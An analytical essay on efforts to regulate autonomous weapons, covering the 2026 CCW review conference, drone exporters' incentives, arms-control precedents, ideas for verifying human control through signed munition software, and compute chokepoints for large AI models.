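The parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. In 2023 they asked their expert group to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, told the group that the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states accepted the draft as a basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

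Seven states then asked the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, to open talks on a binding treaty and finish them within one year. They were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major seller of armed drones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for a binding instrument in a video message to the conference, according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). By midweek, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, Jurist reports.

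The United States wanted voluntary norms and, according to the Guardian, suggested taking five years to settle on a mandate. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but described the American delegates as looking for wording that everyone could accept. On the last night, negotiators argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

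The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Its members will decide only at the end whether the instrument should be legally binding. This is some progress, since the group may now draft a whole instrument instead of its elements. But Russia can still veto both the content and the legal form. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", speaking to Reuters. Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

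Buyers outside the convention had no say. On the final day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several non-member countries. Egypt has bought Chinese armed drones, so a protocol negotiated under the convention would leave out at least one significant customer. Iran has also taken part as an observer and has no veto, so it gives up little by being open to a protocol.

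Turkey, South Korea, France and Germany could resist a binding law in Geneva without taking the blame for its failure, because Russia was already blocking it. Nobody knows whether any of them would have blocked it alone. The next test may come in 2028, if Russia and the United States accept a draft that would restrict what a Turkish or Korean company can sell.

### Why more sellers could make agreement harder

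Becoming an exporter gives a state a stronger reason to use the veto it already has under the convention, which requires the consent of all its members. If each exporter independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposed rule, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 81% with two exporters but only 39% with nine.

Governments seem to follow the largest powers more than one another when deciding whether to sign. The United States signed the REAIM document in Seoul in 2024 but refused to sign the one in Spain, and the number of signatories fell from more than 60 to 35. Delegates in Spain told reporters that uncertainty about relations with Washington had made some countries hesitate to sign. The change in US policy may therefore have reduced the number of signatories more than the arrival of new sellers did. Several of the reluctant exporters might likewise sign quickly if the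 United States changed its policy again.

Export income is another reason to expect resistance. Baykar earns most of its revenue abroad, and Turkey abstained in the UN vote every year from 2023 to 2025. In November 2026 the states that had the technology were the reluctant ones, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). But the votes suggest that fear of an enemy matters at least as much as income. Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which all worry about Russia but were not large exporters of armed drones, abstained in 2024. Poland abstained again in 2025, while Ukraine, which hopes to earn a great deal from its drones, did not.

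An agreement will also become harder to reach over time, because a rule on human control will lose exporters more sales as jamming spreads. Michael Horowitz, a scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations whom Hiebert quotes, fears that negotiations are becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" as armies adopt AI, and every new contract for autonomous munitions widens that gap.

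The third difficulty is that the United States and China could no longer settle the matter by themselves. Together they made only 41% of the military drone transfers in SIPRI's count. The count leaves out loitering munitions, so the two countries' share of the weapons closest to full autonomy is probably smaller still. If they promised to sell only drones with a person in control, customers who disliked the condition would buy from other sellers.

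The two superpowers would still have ways to make others follow. Washington could press other exporters again, as it did over Turkey's helicopters and Israel's sales to China, though it would have less influence over the makers of small drones. Some agreements don't need the exporters' consent. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference, according to American officials.

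### Why more sellers could make agreement easier

A state that sells a weapon widely may one day face it. Rival exporters have already agreed on rules for one such weapon, the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. In November 2002 attackers fired two at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and missed. A year later the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, the United States, Turkey, Ukraine and South Korea, tightened their common rules for exporting these missiles. Members would sell them only to governments, demand consent before any re-export, and check that buyers could store them safely. They also promised to build launch controls into new designs when the technology became available, so that a thief could not fire the missiles.

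Exporters of small attack drones, like exporters of shoulder-fired missiles, fear that such weapons will be used against them. Turkey does not want its munitions to reach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, and Iranian-designed drones have been used to attack both Israel and Ukraine. But shoulder-fired missiles threatened airlines everywhere, including the sellers' own, and governments readily agreed that insurgents should not have them. The rules limited who could have the missiles and left armies free to use them as they liked. A rule on human control would restrict the sellers' best customers and the sellers' own armies, mostly to protect people in other countries.

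The missile rules also suggest that the first agreement to try is a ban on supplying autonomous munitions to non-state groups, backed by serial numbers and storage checks. This would suit almost all the exporters in the table. The obvious exception is Iran, which has supplied weapons to groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis for years. The ban would not limit how governments themselves use the weapons.

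Common rules could also help companies sell. Many states must review a new weapon under international law before their forces use it, and a European army considering a Turkish munition needs to know how the software treats civilians. It has to rely largely on the maker's word or do its own tests. If the exporting states agreed on a standard test, a company could pass it once and show the result to every customer. Germany and France, whose companies sell mainly to other European armies, would gain most. A small Ukrainian company with no reputation abroad might gain too.

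Buyers have not yet asked for much, however. In 2013 Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it has since bought Chinese and Turkish drones in large numbers. It has never publicly said that it asked either seller to guarantee human control. Customers at war care more about whether a weapon will get through jamming than about human control. A standard test could also become a formality that favours companies that can afford to take it. A private certification body could run such a test without a treaty.

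The most ambitious argument is that middle powers can negotiate a treaty without the United States, Russia and China. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the UN convention. Two earlier weapons treaties were made this way. After the convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing states to Ottawa in October 1996, and 14 months later 122 of them signed a treaty. Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months.

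Four of the nine exporters (Turkey, Ukraine, France and Germany) joined the mine treaty, but only France and Germany joined the cluster munitions treaty. An outside treaty on autonomous weapons might attract about as many of them, so Israel, India and Iran would probably stay out, and perhaps Turkey too.

The mine treaty influenced even states that never signed it. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped for more than two decades, and the United States, which had not signed, did not sell them. Customers became embarrassed to buy them, and companies stopped advertising them. If the same happened to munitions that find and attack people without an operator, a Turkish company could lose interest in selling them before Turkey signed a treaty.

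This effect weakened when states felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because of Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it would stop applying the treaty, and the United States sent Ukraine mines in 2024. The six European states are now buying, building or selling attack drones, also because of Russia. Many generals thought they could do without mines, which were an old technology, but few think that about drones that resist jamming.

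### Could a seller's controls show that a buyer keeps its promises?

The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents do not provide for inspections, partly because inspectors cannot see a drone's software from the outside the way they can count tanks and missile silos from the air. A signature lock, which makes a drone accept only the seller's software, might help by stopping the buyer from quietly installing a version that runs without an operator.

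Suppose version 4.2 of an exporter's software lets a munition attack only a target that an operator has marked. The exporter shows the software to an inspector, who tests it and records its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if even one character does. Later the inspector visits the buyer, picks a munition and sends it a random number. A protected chip in the munition calculates the fingerprint of the software on board, signs it and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip, and sends them back. If the fingerprint matches, the munition is running version 4.2. The random number stops the buyer from replaying an old answer.

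The inspector could check a sample of the munitions. If a buyer had altered 100 out of 1,000, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If the buyer had altered only ten, a sample of that size would include one about 18% of the time, and the inspector would need to check roughly 260 to have a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a buyer that has removed human control from its whole arsenal, but poorly for detecting a small secret stock.

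A clean sample is useful only if the buyer cannot change the software after the inspector leaves. The signature lock prevents such changes, so a control that sellers may have installed to protect their revenue would also keep the inspection's findings valid. It would reduce the inspectors' work too, because one signed version may run on thousands of munitions in a dozen armies.

The seller then becomes the weak point, since it holds the signing key and could sign another version for a favoured customer. Browser makers faced a similar problem with the companies that vouch for websites, and responded by making browsers reject certificates that do not appear in a public log. A munition could likewise reject any software that the seller had not entered in a log that inspectors can read. The seller could still hide an autonomous mode inside an approved version, to be unlocked by a code. Inspectors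 might miss it, because a fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show how a neural network will behave, and their tests might never trigger the hidden mode.

A location log poses a different problem, because the buyer has the most to lose from it. Satellite navigation is accurate to a few metres, so a reliable log could have settled whether the Malian Akinci that Algeria shot down in 2025 had crossed the border. Turkey may even have such a log. But whichever government it contradicted could claim that Turkey had edited the record or that someone had jammed the drone's receiver.

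| Party | What it fears | What might reassure it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Inspectors or rivals could learn how its software works | Inspectors test the software on the seller's premises and take away only the fingerprint |
| Buyer | The log could tell an enemy where its drones are | The buyer keeps the log and reveals only the entries for a disputed attack |
| Inspector | The seller or the buyer could forge the record | The drone signs its own records, and an outside body holds their fingerprints |

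The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of the approach in the last row in 2013. An army would record each attack, including the operator's decision, and give a treaty organisation only a digital fingerprint of the record. If someone later accused the army of letting a machine choose the target, it could produce that record without revealing anything about other attacks, and the organisation could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it. The army could still refuse to produce the record or say that the equipment had failed, so the treaty would have to treat a missing record as suspicious.

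Nuclear inspectors have solved part of this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency installs its own cameras and seals in other countries' plants, and a state can examine the equipment first to make sure it can't be used for spying. Both sides can trust the readings because no single party controls them. But while this equipment can stay in place at an enrichment plant, a loitering munition destroys its own chip and camera when it hits the target. Any useful record would have to reach the ground station before impact, and jamming could prevent that in exactly the attacks where the software had acted alone.

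Sellers' controls also cannot help when the seller is breaking the rule. Turkey and the Emirates both delivered weapons to Libya in breach of a UN embargo, and logs held in Ankara or Abu Dhabi would not have exposed the deliveries. A verification system that relied on exporters would therefore need outside inspectors with a right to see the exporters' records, which none of the exporters in the table has offered.

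### Large AI models and small battlefield ones

"International agreements on AI" can also mean limits on the most powerful general-purpose models, a separate subject that middle-power arms exporters affect much less. Those models need far more hardware. Suppose a company trains a leading model on 100,000 specialised chips for 90 days, or nine million chip-days. The site would draw around 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. An engineer might train a model to recognise armoured vehicles with eight such chips, which would fit in an office, running for five days. That is 40 chip-days, so the leading model takes 225,000 times as much computing.

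An inspector could find a large AI training site from its power lines and cooling plant, and a government could require its owner to report what it trains there. The site's chips also depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the special memory they need. States that controlled these supplies could require buyers to make promises about what they train. There is no comparable chokepoint for the small computers in attack drones, and Russia buys these computers through resellers despite sanctions.

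A limit on large AI models could cover military command software that a treaty on autonomous weapons might miss. For example, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's planning system during their 2026 operations against Iran, including to assess intelligence and plan strikes. Neither the limit nor the treaty would cover a small model in a munition that still needs an operator's approval.

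Some AI companies have tried to keep their large models out of weapons by limiting how they supply them. When OpenAI took over Anthropic's role with the Pentagon in early 2026, Hiebert reports, its head of national security argued that nobody could build its models directly into a weapon because the company would provide them only through the cloud. That would stop a drone from using the model once its link is cut, but an officer could still use the model's list of targets, and engineers could still use it to write a drone's software. Hiebert adds that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has encouraged defence start-ups to put AI models on the battlefield itself.

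Large models could also become easier to hide. Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing, and may learn to split training across several smaller sites. Once somebody publishes a model, anyone can run a reduced copy on modest hardware. Limits on large clusters would therefore do more to slow the first appearance of a dangerous ability than its later spread. Battlefield AI has already spread, so agreements on it have to rely on rules about conduct, sales and records.

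### What coalitions of middle powers have proposed

Middle powers have made many proposals on military AI and agreed on principles. In February 2025 France led about two dozen governments in a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. That September an international commission of experts advising the REAIM summits recommended that people be responsible for a military AI system at every stage, from design to use, and that AI never be able to authorise a nuclear strike. It also asked for a permanent forum on military AI and a network of specialists to help states that lack expertise. The 35 states that signed in Spain drew on the commission's report, according to Hiebert.

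Hiebert wants these states to create a code of conduct on autonomous weapons and a way to hold one another to account, and to preserve both until the military powers see their value. Rules have survived a lack of interest before, and a finished text would save years if a disaster changed minds in Washington or Moscow. But four of the exporters in the table signed in Spain, and a code that applied only to them would leave their customers free to buy from Israel, Turkey or China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said most governments at the summit were in a prisoner's dilemma, since they want limits but do not want to fall behind an adversary.

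A code on exports would be more specific than any agreement signed so far. The four signatories could promise to require buyers of their munitions to keep an operator in the decision to attack, and to publish the clause that says so. Ukraine already demands written guarantees from the governments that license its drones, so it would only need to add one sentence to them. France and Germany would have an extra reason to join, because the code would reduce the risk of a scandal like the one that led Canada to stop selling cameras to Turkey.

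Coalitions of governments have mostly asked for access to the most powerful AI models, not limits on them. In November 2025 Australia, Canada and India announced a technology partnership that includes AI adoption. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that democracies should cooperate on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the superpowers and the giant American cloud companies. At a summit in New Delhi in February, nearly 90 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration about spreading the benefits of AI.

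Late in 2025 the non-government researchers Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues went further, proposing that middle powers agree not to build AI far beyond human ability and use trade restrictions to press other countries to join. The plan depends on states such as the Netherlands and South Korea withholding goods that the United States and China badly want. South Korea sells memory chips to companies in both countries and relies on American troops for its defence, so it would risk far more by withholding chips than by signing a statement about drones.
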